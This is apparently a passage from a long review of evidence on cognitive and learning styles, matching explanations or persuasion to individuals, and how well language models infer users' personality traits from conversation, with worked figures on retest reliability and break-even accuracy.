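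The Myers-Briggs Company argues that anyone who calls its test invalid must say the same about the Big Five, because scores on the two are correlated. The correlations show that Myers-Briggs scores measure something real, but they don't support sorting people into types, because they are between continuous scores.

Need for cognition is narrower. Cacioppo and Petty introduced a questionnaire to measure it in 1982. The common short version has 18 statements, including some about preferring complex problems to simple ones. People who score high tend to remember more of an argument and care more about its quality.

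The formula lets us compare these measures on one scale. Gnambs (2014), a meta-analysis, found a typical short-term retest correlation of about 0.82 for Big Five questionnaires, and Sadowski and Gülgöz (1992) found 0.88 for need for cognition. The last column shows how many people would stay in the same half on a retest if researchers split each score at the median.

| Measure | Time between tests | Retest correlation | Same half both times |
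|---|---|---|---|
| Riding, verbal-imagery | A week to a month | 0.30–0.45 | 60–65% |
| Riding, wholist-analytic | A week to a month | 0.42–0.55 | 64–69% |
| Myers-Briggs scales | Up to 15 weeks | 0.81–0.86 | 80–83% |
| Big Five | Short intervals | About 0.82 | About 80% |
| Need for cognition | Seven weeks | 0.88 | 84% |

Big Five scores are no steadier than Myers-Briggs scores. If researchers split each of the five traits into high and low, making 32 types, only about a third of people would keep their type on retest. The Big Five has an advantage because researchers normally report each trait as a continuous score, so a small change in a person's answers produces a small change in the result.

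The Big Five also have a better record of prediction. Soto (2019) repeated 78 published tests of links between the traits and outcomes such as health, relationships and work. About 87% of the links replicated, though they were weaker on average than in the original studies. The individual links are modest. Richardson, Abraham and Bond (2012) found that conscientiousness and need for cognition each correlated with university grades at 0.19, which is lower than the 0.225 correlation between field independence and schoolwork. An ability test would also predict school results, so the higher correlation doesn't make field independence a better measure of style. Need for cognition is at least meant to measure enjoyment of thinking rather than skill at it, although the two are somewhat correlated.

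### The attempt to rebuild cognitive style

Defenders of cognitive style can reply that a bad test doesn't disprove what it was meant to measure. *Cognitive style*, a doctoral thesis by Peterson, a critic of Riding's test, presents two new tests of Riding's dimensions and describes them as reliable. At least some of the instability therefore came from Riding's items and scoring. But defenders would still need evidence that a reliable ratio of reaction times predicts how someone thinks outside the test.

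The psychologist Maria Kozhevnikov has made the most ambitious attempt to defend the idea of cognitive style. In a 2007 review, she argued that the field had gone wrong by inventing a new style for every new task. She proposed treating styles as habits for handling information that operate at different levels, from perception up to decisions about how to approach a problem. In *Cognitive Style as Environmentally Sensitive Individual Differences in Cognition*, she, Evans and Kosslyn then arranged existing styles in a grid by level of processing and by kind of habit, such as how much someone depends on context, or whether they work by rules or by intuition. In this grid, field dependence is context dependence at the level of perception, so it is no longer meant to explain social behavior or financial decisions.

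A grid would organize many of the overlapping opposites in the Coffield review, but it wouldn't make the tests used to fill it more reliable. It also makes a broad label harder to justify, because Colin could rely on rules in one kind of task and intuition in another.

Kozhevnikov's work on visual thinking offers better evidence. In 2005, she, Kosslyn and Shephard divided people who think in pictures into two groups. "Object visualizers" form detailed, colourful images and are good at recognizing blurred pictures, while "spatial visualizers" are good at imagining how shapes rotate. Visual artists tended to be in the first group, and scientists and engineers in the second. Each group outperforms the other at something, a pattern Witkin's tests failed to show. A critic could still call these abilities rather than styles, since the scores measure how well people do each task. But a pattern of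 strengths is more informative than a single ranking, and it suggests that the category of "visual learner" combines people who differ in important ways.

Their more fluid definition of style, which has it constantly adapting to the environment, might explain low stability over ten years, but not over a week in which little has happened to the person. If styles did change that quickly, an assistant would have no reason to store them.

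Careful tests can detect people's habits of thought in particular tasks, and the Cognitive Style Index may be useful for research on how managers make decisions. People also differ, reliably and by degrees, in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. None of this supports sorting users into analytical and intuitive types, and even a sound measure wouldn't show whether matching answers to it helps anyone. An assistant with a legitimate reason to consider need for cognition should treat a user's score as an uncertain estimate of where they fall on a scale. A user who scores high may still want a two-line answer late at night when a mortgage offer is about to expire.

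## Whether people do better when teaching or explanation matches their style

A crude questionnaire that helped teachers predict which students would learn more from diagrams would be worth using, even if nobody agreed on what it measured. The matching hypothesis therefore needs its own test.

### The test that Pashler and colleagues set

Four American psychologists, Pashler, McDaniel, Rohrer and Bjork, described such a test in *Learning Styles*, their 2008 review. To support the hypothesis, researchers have to:

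1. sort people into two or more groups by style
2. assign the people in each group to different teaching methods at random
3. give everyone the same test afterwards
4. show that the method that works best for one group is not the one that works best for another.

Random assignment matters because the most motivated students might otherwise all choose the same method, which would make it look better than it is. The final step requires a crossover interaction, which is easy to confuse with other results. Suppose researchers explain rate caps to people using either pictures or text, then give them a quiz marked out of 100. The scores below are invented.

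| Possible result | Visual learners, pictures | Visual learners, text | Verbal learners, pictures | Verbal learners, text | Supports matching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns more from pictures | 80 | 60 | 75 | 65 | No |
| Each group learns more from its own format | 80 | 60 | 60 | 75 | Yes |
| Each group learns more from its own format, but visual learners score higher overall | 90 | 80 | 60 | 70 | Yes |

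In the top row, visual learners score 20 points higher with pictures than with text, and verbal learners score 10 points higher. The groups differ, but a teacher who knew this would give everyone pictures and wouldn't need the questionnaire. A graph can obscure the fact that pictures are best for both groups. If researchers put the two methods along the bottom and draw one line for each group, the lines cross, because visual learners score higher than verbal learners with pictures and lower with text.

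Cuevas and Dawson (2018) studied 183 students, telling some to visualize a series of statements and others to think about how they would pronounce them. The students who visualized the statements remembered more, whether they were visual or auditory learners.

The test also allows one group to be better at everything, as in the bottom row, so a style can be useful even if it is mixed up with ability. A result in which visual learners did best with text and verbal learners with pictures would count too, since a teacher would still need to know each student's style. Pashler and colleagues also accept that sorting people could be worthwhile if a method helped one group and made no difference to the other. An assistant could use such a finding to save people time by leaving out long worked examples that wouldn't help them. But Pashler and colleagues found no such result for learning styles.

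### What happened when researchers ran it

By 2008 there were several thousand articles on learning styles, but Pashler and colleagues found only one study of classroom teaching that might meet their standard of evidence. In that study, Sternberg and colleagues (1999) tested 324 gifted high school students and picked out 112 who were much stronger in analytical, creative or practical ability than in the other two. The students took a psychology course that emphasized one of these abilities or, for a control group, memory. Those whose course matched their strength did better on two of the three kinds of assessment. But the researchers removed outlying scores without explaining why, and they didn't report the average marks for each condition. They also sorted students by ability, whereas commercial learning-style tests mostly ask about preferences.

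Better-designed studies found no benefit from matching. Massa and Mayer (2006) gave college students a computer lesson on electronics, with help screens that contained either extra text or diagrams. They tried nearly 20 ways of separating visual from verbal learners, and none identified people who learned more from matched help. The students' stated preferences predicted which kind of help they chose when they had a choice, but had little to do with their measured abilities or what they learned.

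Cook and colleagues (2009) tested 123 doctors training in internal medicine. They expected "sensing" learners to do better if they saw a clinical problem before the information needed to solve it, and "intuitive" learners to do better with the information first. They found no sign of this. The result is relevant to an assistant that gives one user the figures first and another the background first, though doctors studying medicine are not typical of people asking about mortgages.

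A few negative results can't rule out every possible style. Pashler and colleagues noted that many versions of the idea had never been properly tested, and they recommended against using styles in schools because supporting evidence was missing.

### Crossovers that do occur

Researchers have had more success when they sort people by what they know or can do. The expertise reversal effect is one example, and Callender and McDaniel (2007) found another. They had students read a chapter of a psychology textbook with or without questions inserted in the text. Students who had trouble connecting what they read into a coherent whole learned more about the points the questions covered. Better readers gained nothing from the questions and remembered the rest of the chapter better without them. The study used only one chapter in a laboratory, but there was a reason to expect the better format to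 depend on the reader, since the questions supplied a structure that only some readers needed.

Cramer, Post and Behr (1989) gave fourth graders a version of Witkin's embedded-figures test, the hidden-shapes test of field dependence. They then taught the children fractions, either through teacher-led lessons or by letting them work through guided examples at their own pace. On the harder problems, children who were good at finding hidden shapes did better after working at their own pace, and the others did better after the teacher-led lessons. This result supports matching teaching to cognitive style only if the test measures style, and the researchers treated it as a measure of ability, which fits the later evidence on school achievement. Studies that used other ability tests often failed to find the same pattern, and one found nearly the opposite.

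There is also some evidence that people learn better when teaching matches their personality. Several studies sorted students by locus of control, which is how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Students who credited or blamed themselves tended to learn better with less guidance, while those who credited or blamed outside forces tended to learn better with more. Some of these results were only marginally significant, and one disappeared on a test several weeks later. If the pattern holds up, it would support adjusting how much guidance people get, but an assistant could also do that by watching how they cope with a problem.

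### The 2024 meta-analysis

The most favourable evidence for matching comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 21 studies with 1,712 participants in total. Each study compared instruction in a person's supposed sensory style, such as visual or auditory, with instruction in another style. People did better with matched instruction, with an average effect of g = 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who received matched instruction would outscore a randomly chosen person who did not about 59% of the time.

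An average like this can occur without a crossover. In the top row of the invented table, people average 72.5 with matched instruction (pictures for visual learners and text for verbal learners) and 67.5 with mismatched instruction, so matching appears to be worth five points. But the average would be 77.5 if everyone got pictures, so the best policy is to ignore styles.

Real studies show the same pattern. Ge (2021) taught grammar online to 140 college students using either on-screen text or narration. Visual learners did much better with text, which matched their style (g = 1.20), but auditory learners did worse with narration, which matched theirs (g = −0.74). The two effects average 0.23 in favour of matching, even though both groups learned more from text.

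This is why the researchers also counted crossovers, where matching helped at least two styles on the same outcome measure. They found crossovers on only 11 of 42 measures, or 26%. Even that may overstate the benefit of matching, because any positive effect counted, however small. If matching did nothing and each group's result were equally likely to be positive or negative, both groups in a two-group study would have positive results a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough, since measures from the same study tend to agree, and a format that is better for everyone makes crossovers rarer. Still, learning styles aren't needed to explain a rate of 26%.

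The studies had other weaknesses. Only five met the researchers' quality standards, and most of those with a crossover did not. The researchers reported that all the studies lasted a single session. About 85% left out people whose scores didn't fit clearly into a style. One study of fifth graders kept 34 children and excluded 73, and another picked 42 university students from a pool of 223. An assistant can't exclude users who don't fit clearly into a style.

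Results also varied widely. The researchers estimated the variance of the true effects between studies at 0.77, or a standard deviation of about 0.88, nearly three times the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, matching would make people learn less in more than a third of studies like these. Differences in study design, the styles involved and study quality did not explain the variation, so nobody could predict when matching would help.

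The researchers concluded that the benefits of matching were too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use. They compared matching with improvements that work without sorting learners by style. When a lesson has pictures, replacing written words with spoken ones has an effect size of about 0.70. Dividing a lesson into segments that learners move through at their own pace has an effect size of 0.32.

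### Why another review found almost nothing

In 2025, John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary of the University of Melbourne reported a much smaller effect. According to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), they drew on 17 earlier meta-analyses and found an average effect size (d) of 0.04 in studies that tested matching. At that size, a person with matched instruction would outscore a person without it about 51% of the time. Whitfield, in *From Categories to Clarity*, puts the total number of participants at about 105,000.

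Part of the gap comes from what each team combined. The 2024 team combined individual experiments on sensory styles. Hattie and O'Leary combined earlier meta-analyses, so their average depends on what earlier reviewers counted as a style. For example, Peterson and Meissel (2015) combined 15 studies that used Riding's Cognitive Styles Analysis and found effects close to zero, according to *Learning Styles*, an Australian Catholic University guide for teachers. Riding's test is so unreliable that matching based on it could hardly have worked.

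But Aslaksen and Lorås (2018), in *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, combined an earlier set of studies on sensory styles and found no overall benefit from matching. When individual results range from large gains to large losses, adding or removing a few studies can change the average a lot. The two estimates are also closer than they seem, because the 2024 interval starts at 0.05, so the larger average is compatible with an effect barely above zero.

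Hattie and O'Leary also found an average correlation of 0.24 (equivalent to a d of about 0.49) between learning styles and achievement in studies that did not test matching. These studies measured whether students with certain styles did better, not whether matching teaching to a student's style helped. For example, students who say on a questionnaire that they like to break a topic into parts and analyse it may get better grades because that is a good way to study. The correlation would be just as strong if every student had the same teacher and textbook, so it doesn't show whether the other students would improve if someone taught them differently.

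Hattie and O'Leary argue that much of this research confuses styles with strategies. A teacher who sees analysis as a style, rather than as a strategy to teach everyone, might stop asking some students to do it. Hattie told EducationHQ that researchers had moved from testing whether matching helps to looking for correlations, which makes it easier to publish a positive result about learning styles without testing the claim that made them popular.

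Both teams therefore reject matching in practice, despite their different averages. The 2024 team prefers to give everyone material that combines formats, such as text with pictures, and Hattie and O'Leary prefer to teach students to choose strategies that suit the task. When the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that rates teaching methods, updated its review in October 2025, it found no studies that met its criteria and declined to estimate an effect.

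Part of the case against matching is its cost. Pashler and colleagues point out that schools would have to test students, train teachers and prepare several versions of each lesson. This objection is much weaker for an AI assistant. But even if an assistant can match easily, giving everyone the better format is also easy and works better.

### What happens when people believe in their style

People who expect a format to suit them may try harder when they get it. In most studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, participants answered questions about their style before the lesson, so some may have known when the lesson was meant to suit them.

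Moser and Zumbach (2015) tested this by giving students a learning-styles questionnaire and then telling them a false result. Students did better when the material matched the style they were told they had, but matching it to their actual scores made no difference.

An assistant could produce the same effect by telling Ruth that it had prepared an explanation for intuitive thinkers. She might read it more carefully, but she might also conclude that tables were not for her and skip the one with her maximum payment. The assistant could motivate her without the false belief by telling her that the explanation was good and that most people who worked through it understood rate caps, provided this was true.

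### Need for cognition and explanations by AI

Need for cognition is a much better measure than most measures of cognitive style, so it allows a fairer test of matching. For *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), Cau and Spano ran an online experiment that asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications. After a practice round, each person judged eight applications and earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

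Cau and Spano assigned people to one of six conditions. One group got no help from AI. Another saw an AI system's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The remaining four groups got all of this plus one kind of explanation:

- similar past applications and what the AI predicted for them
- a chart of how much each detail, such as income, counted for or against the applicant
- an if-then rule that led to the recommendation
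- examples of changes to the application that would have reversed the recommendation, known as counterfactuals.

The researchers measured need for cognition with six questions and split people at the median. They expected high scorers to make better use of the explanations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47). The estimate for accuracy is precise enough to exclude a large difference. If low scorers were right 60% of the time, high scorers would be right between about 56% and 65% of the time. Both groups also ranked the application as most important to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the other information about the AI's recommendation.

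This counts against the idea that need for cognition determines how well people use explanations, but it does not fully test matching. Cau and Spano compared the two groups' overall results. Suppose people with high scores were right 65% of the time with rules and 55% with counterfactuals, and people with low scores showed the opposite pattern. Both groups would average 60%, so comparing their averages would not show that each did better with a different kind of explanation. Researchers would have to compare the kinds of explanation within each group to detect this, which would take far more than 288 people.

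People's impressions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they worked. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the charts, yet counterfactuals seemed to improve accuracy at least as much. Neither improvement met the researchers' strict threshold. An assistant that chose explanations by asking people which were clearest might well have dropped counterfactuals.

Earlier experiments on need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, disagree. Millecamp and colleagues (2019) found that explanations of music recommendations made people with low scores more confident in their playlists and people with high scores less confident. These opposite effects were on confidence, and they did not reappear in a follow-up in which the explanations were always visible. In a study of nutrition advice, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) gave people explanations without a recommendation,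 and people with high scores learned more from them. This would widen the gap between the two groups, but it doesn't show that a different kind of explanation would have been better for people with low scores.

### A tutor that adapts to personality

Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, built a language-model tutor that adapts to a student's Big Five personality traits. They used earlier research to link each of 17 teaching strategies to high or low scores on particular traits. For example, the tutor might reassure an anxious student that mistakes are normal and use role-play with an outgoing one.

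Before replying, the tutor selects one of the student's traits, picks a strategy from the list for that trait, and plans how to use it. A second component then writes the reply. Rooein and colleagues compared this tutor with an ordinary one and with one that was given the student's personality but no list of strategies. Each tutor discussed 20 pictures and stories with simulated third graders who together covered every combination of high and low traits.

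Judges preferred the adaptive tutor, but it matters who the students were and what the judges assessed.

| Part of the study | Whose data it used | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and chat logs from an Italian high school | 110 real students with an ordinary AI tutor | Personality, and how the tutor taught |
| Check on whether the tutor applied its strategies | Simulated students | Whether the strategy appeared in the plan |
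| Comparisons by three language models | Simulated students | Which conversation the models preferred |
| Comparisons by crowd workers and four expert teachers | Simulated students | Which conversation people preferred |

No part of the study measured learning. The real students never used the adaptive tutor, and their data mainly showed which personality profiles were common. The crowd workers' preferences are doubtful evidence, because the workers agreed with one another only slightly and fewer than half passed the attention checks. The four teachers' judgments are better evidence. They preferred the adaptive tutor on all five qualities they judged, including motivation, empathy and how well it suited the student's personality. But they were reading transcripts, so they could judge only whether the tutoring looked good.

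Matching is also easier in the simulation than in a classroom. The simulated student's behavior and the tutor's expectations came from the same personality profile, so the tutor never had to work out what the student was like. A language model playing an anxious child will probably respond well to reassurance because anxious children do in the text it learned from.

Even the teachers' preference may have little to do with matching. Motivational encouragement and step-by-step help made up about 60% of the tutor's strategies, and both could benefit almost any eight-year-old. Researchers could test this by giving the tutor the same list of strategies but another student's personality profile. If teachers liked those conversations just as much, the profile would be unnecessary. Rooein and colleagues acknowledge that testing in real classrooms would be the strongest validation, and say they lacked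 the time and access for a second round with students.

### Being persuaded and understanding

Matching has its best record in persuasion. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants in total, in which researchers matched messages to people's goals, values or other motives. A message to recruit volunteers, for example, might emphasize networking to people who want to meet others, and benefits to society to people who want to do good. Matching increased persuasion by an average r of 0.20 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22), or a d of about 0.41, which is larger than the most favourable estimate for learning styles.

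A motive is not a cognitive style, so the comparison needs care. The average also covers several kinds of matching. Effects were larger when researchers matched messages to a person's situation than to lasting differences between people, and larger when they created the motive than when they measured an existing one. Both findings suggest smaller effects for an assistant that infers a lasting style from a conversation, because it would be matching answers to a lasting difference that the user already has.

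A matched message can also look effective because it was compared with a bad one. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) distinguishes messages that ignore people's motives from messages that conflict with them. In an experiment with 689 Americans, appeals to volunteer were less successful when they conflicted with people's reasons for volunteering, especially their most important reasons. In another, with 1,101 people, showing liberals an appeal to conservative values, or conservatives an appeal to liberal values, reduced persuasion more than a matched appeal increased it.

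This strengthens the case for a neutral default. If a matched message is one unit more persuasive than a neutral one, and a conflicting message is two units less persuasive, an assistant would have to guess users' styles correctly more than two-thirds of the time for matching to work better than giving everyone the neutral message. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues similarly suggest that a generic message can be the better choice in some situations.

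More importantly, these experiments measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and people can change all three without understanding anything better. Suppose a lender wants to sell fixed-rate mortgages. It tells Ruth that she will never lie awake over interest rates again, and tells Colin, who likes numbers, that he can lock in his costs for 25 years. If both sign, the matched messages have worked, even if neither borrower knows that the fixed loan starts about $110 a month higher or how far the variable payment could rise.

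In a test of understanding, they would have to state those two figures. Matched messages might help, perhaps because people pay more attention to something that addresses their concerns. But Ruth could also stop reading once she felt reassured. An r of 0.20 for persuasion doesn't show which of these happens, and the difference matters for an assistant that is supposed to explain a loan.

### Whether liking a format is enough

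Defenders of matching can accept all of this evidence and still argue that the experiments measured the wrong thing. Most of them gave people a fixed lesson and tested them on it, whereas people using an assistant can stop reading whenever they like. A user who enjoys an assistant's explanations may ask more questions, read to the end and come back the next day, which could help them even if each explanation teaches them no more than one in another style would.

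The gain could be large. Suppose a short course on mortgages has ten lessons, and Ruth finishes eight if she likes the format but only five if she doesn't. If she learns the same amount per lesson either way, she learns 60% more from the format she likes. Even if she learned 10% less per lesson in that format, she would still learn 44% more overall. A single-session experiment that required everyone to finish the lesson would not measure this benefit, and its results might suggest that her preferred format was worse.

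This is a good argument, and the studies of learning styles don't refute it. Massa and Mayer's students chose the help they said they preferred, so people would plausibly use such help more. But they wouldn't necessarily learn more. One tutor in Adak and colleagues' review was engaging but no more effective.

People can also prefer a format because it takes less effort. Pashler and colleagues describe experiments in which learners expected to do better after the less effective kind of practice. Spreading practice out or mixing types of problem feels slower but often helps people remember more later. The Australian Catholic University guide notes that rereading feels easier than answering practice questions and often teaches less. Ruth might enjoy reading three explanations of rate caps and still be unable to calculate her highest payment, when one practice question could have taught her how,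 even if it irritated her.

The argument also doesn't depend on cognitive styles, since an assistant can let people choose what they enjoy. A theory about how Ruth thinks would be useful only if it were better than her own choices at predicting what would keep her engaged.

An experiment could settle this by letting people use an assistant as much or as little as they liked for several weeks. Some would get a standard format, some a format matched to their measured style, and some a format they had chosen themselves. Researchers would record how much each person used the assistant, then give everyone the same test a month after the last session. If the people who chose their own format used the assistant as much and remembered as much as the people matched by style, there would be no reason to infer a style.

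## How well a language model can judge a user from conversation

Tailoring answers to a user's cognitive style only works if the assistant judges that style correctly, and it must do so from the conversation alone. Researchers can't check its guesses because no test of cognitive style is sound enough to check them against. They have mostly tested language models on the Big Five personality traits instead, comparing the models' guesses with people's questionnaire scores. This is easier than judging someone's cognitive style from a single line, because the traits are better established and the models usually get far more text.

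### Guesses compared with questionnaire scores

In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) used interviews with 555 American adults who were adjusting to difficult events or changes, such as stress at work or a health condition. Each person also filled in a ten-question Big Five questionnaire in the same session, which gave usable scores for 518 of them. The researchers gave the transcripts to GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and asked each model to score each person from 1 to 5 on each trait.

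The models' guesses correlated weakly, if at all, with the questionnaire scores. The highest correlation was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness, and no model got above 0.15 on any other trait. Llama's guesses about extraversion and neuroticism had slight negative correlations (−0.10). When the models predicted people's answers to individual questions, the highest correlation was 0.27, on whether the person tends to be lazy, and all three models had negative correlations on whether the person is outgoing. Telling the models to reason step by step did not make their trait scores more accurate.

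Most of the models' guesses were within one point of the person's score, but on a five-point scale, always guessing 3 would be that close for everyone who scored between 2 and 4. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement. Its highest value in the main comparison of traits was 0.058. The models also overestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness, putting nearly 300 more people in the high group than scored high on the questionnaire.

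When the researchers cut the interviews to roughly 100 words, most correlations fell below 0.06. With roughly 1,000 words they reached about 0.22, and using the full interview did not raise them further. Colin's mortgage question, at fewer than 20 words, is much shorter than even the 100-word excerpts.

The correlations may be low partly because the questionnaire has only two questions per trait. But if its reliability were 0.7, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with its scores at 0.84 (the square root of 0.7), and correcting for this would raise the best correlation only from 0.25 to 0.30. The same team's earlier study of 102 people, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), found correlations between −0.09 and 0.20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

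Models do better when they can ask about personality. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people hold 20 short chats each with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then complete a 50-item Big Five inventory. A second model scored each person from all their chats. The correlations between its scores and the inventory ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Extraversion probably had the highest correlation because the chatbot asked about it. One of its opening questions was whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, which is close to a questionnaire item.

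These figures are rough because they come from only 33 people, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent for three traits because the average scores did not differ significantly. But two methods can give the same average and still rank people quite differently, so the correlations are the better guide.

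An older experiment suggests that accuracy depends on the purpose of the conversation. Peters and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 Americans to chat with a bot, and GPT-4 then estimated their traits, according to a summary in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025). The average correlation was about 0.44 when the bot's task was to assess personality, and lowest when the bot acted as a neutral assistant, the condition most like ordinary use of ChatGPT.

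Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and four small open models could identify personality traits in existing stream-of-consciousness essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. For each text, they asked whether the writer showed a given trait, yes or no. No combination of model and instructions was consistently reliable, and none beat the best older systems, which are typically right about 60% of the time. Detailed descriptions of the traits reduced the number of unusable answers but biased the models toward yes. Even a high accuracy score could have meant little. Only 2,512 of the 14,221 Reddit texts were labeled "conscientious", so always answering no would have been 82% accurate.

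In a 2024 study by Derner and colleagues, 155 Czechs each wrote four short letters. Their partners and two outside raters judged their personalities more accurately than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 often rated people high on a trait and rarely rated them low.

Language models have done much better on different tasks. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* reports that Cao and Kosinski (2024) had ChatGPT-4 rate the personalities of 226 public figures, and that its ratings correlated with the public's at 0.76 to 0.87. But the model had learned about famous people from its training data, and it agreed with the public most closely about the best-known ones. It would have no such knowledge of Ruth. Park and colleagues (2024) gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, and the models reproduced those people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did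 two weeks later. This suggests that a model can learn a lot about someone who talks about their life for two hours, but few people do that before asking an assistant about a mortgage.

Companies have since released much stronger models than these studies used, which would probably improve some of the results. An assistant with years of a user's conversations would also have more evidence than one interview provides. But a stronger model still can't recover what the user hasn't revealed. If anxious and calm people ask about rate caps in the same few words, the model can't tell from the question which of them are anxious.

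### The same conversation, judged four times

Models can make wrong guesses very consistently. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same interviews and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 if the scores hardly change between runs. The ICC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five traits. It was 1.00 for conscientiousness, but even the best model in the study produced conscientiousness scores that had a correlation of only 0.25 with the questionnaire results.

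*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States*, which came out in May 2026, tested repeatability much more broadly. The researchers divided 15 Polish call-centre conversations into 552 segments and had three models judge each segment four times. The models produced up to 213 measures of the caller and the conversation. For each measure, the researchers calculated

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W),

where B is the variation between segments, W is the variation between runs on the same segment, and k is the number of runs. With four runs, if B is five times W, the ICC is (5 − 1)/(5 + 3), or 0.5. The researchers called a measure good at 0.75 and excellent at 0.9.

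| Model | Average ICC for "cognitive style" measures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o audio | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 1 |

Many of these measures are features of the text, such as sentence length, so their instability is surprising. A few lines of code would give the same average sentence length every time, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had an ICC of only 0.57 on that measure and 0.26 on a readability score. A designer who wants these numbers should calculate them instead of asking a language model, though they would still be weak evidence of how anyone thinks.

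The repeatability problem for this category largely disappeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but newer models were not more consistent in every category. On measures that the researchers grouped under "personalization", the average ICC fell from 0.98 in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.85 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 31 of the 213 measures had excellent ICCs in all three models, and only nine of those had nearly identical values in every pair of models. Ruth's profile could therefore change when a company replaced its model, even if Ruth hadn't changed.

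This was also the easiest possible test of stability, because the models judged identical recordings. A user might write four worried paragraphs on Monday and one brisk line on Thursday. To find out whether a model would label that user the same way both times, researchers would have to collect conversations from the same people on different days.

### When a guess is good enough to act on

An assistant that tailors answers to cognitive style has to turn an uncertain score into a decision, such as whether to give someone the analytical or the intuitive version of an answer. Guesses that correlate with true scores at 0.3 would put about 60% of people on the correct side of the median, compared with 50% by chance, using the same formula as for the psychological tests.

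Whether 60% is enough depends on the break-even rule from earlier, l/(g + l), where g is the gain from a right match and l is the loss from a wrong one. If the two are equal, any guess better than chance helps. If the loss is twice the gain, guesses have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

The table below shows both cases for an answer that saves the user ten seconds if the guess is right. A wrong guess wastes ten seconds in one case and twenty in the other.

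| Source of the guess | r | Right side of the median | Average saving if l = g | Average saving if l = 2g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 58% | 1.6 seconds | −2.6 seconds |
| Illustration | 0.30 | 60% | 1.9 seconds | −2.1 seconds |
| Chatbot assessing personality (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% | 2.9 seconds | −0.6 seconds |
| Guided chats, best trait (Matšenas and colleagues) | 0.58 | 70% | 3.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

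If a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a right guess does good, two-thirds of guesses must be right to offset the harm, which corresponds to a correlation of exactly 0.5. Only the best-predicted trait from the guided chats reaches that level, and the people in those chats had answered 20 sets of questions about themselves. In the earlier example, where a wrong guess wasted thirty seconds, the correlation would have to be about 0.71.

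For some changes of format, wrong guesses in either direction could plausibly do equal harm. If Colin gets a paragraph when he would have liked a table, he loses a few seconds. But if an assistant leaves out the highest possible loan payment because a user seems intuitive, she could take out a loan she can't afford, in exchange for an answer that is slightly more comfortable to read.

The calculation counts all mistakes equally, although many involve people near the median, who would probably be almost equally happy with either version. But a weak guess often misplaces people far from the median too. At r = 0.3, someone one standard deviation above the median has a 62% chance of being placed on the correct side of it. Someone two standard deviations above, higher than about 98% of people, has a 74% chance.

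The assistant could also tailor answers only when its guess is extreme and give everyone else the neutral answer. At r = 0.3, a guess has to be about 1.4 standard deviations from the average to be right two-thirds of the time, and only about 17% of users would get such a guess. This policy makes sense only if extreme scores are trustworthy, and models tend to rate people too high on some traits. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. Piastra and Catellani (2025) found that GPT-4's stated confidence in its personality estimates was a poor guide to their accuracy, according to Matšenas and colleagues.

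All of this assumes that people do better with answers that fit their style. Most of the evidence on learning styles suggests they don't. If so, g, the gain from a correct match, is zero, and even perfect guesses would not justify tailoring.

### Reading the user model inside a language model

A model's answers can depend on a guess about the user that the model never states. Asking the model may not reveal that guess, so researchers look for it in the model's internal activity. The 2024 dashboard used a separate probe for each of four characteristics. With newer methods, researchers cover more characteristics and pay more attention to whether the guess affects what the model does.

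Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, developed one such method at Transluce, an AI research organization. They begin with what they call a revealed belief. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its answer reveals an assumption that the user lives in Japan. The researchers used this idea to train a decoder:

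1. They wrote descriptions that revealed something about a user, such as living in Europe, and questions whose answers depended on it.
2. They kept the pairs in which the model's answer fitted the description, which left up to about 109,000 examples.
3. They trained a second language model, the decoder, to take in the first model's internal activity and answer ordinary questions about the user.

The researchers then tried the decoder on real conversations between people and chatbots. It matched people's self-reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time. The decoder therefore detected the model's assumptions better than it detected people's reported gender, as a tool for inspecting models should. Some of the model's wrong assumptions may follow group stereotypes.

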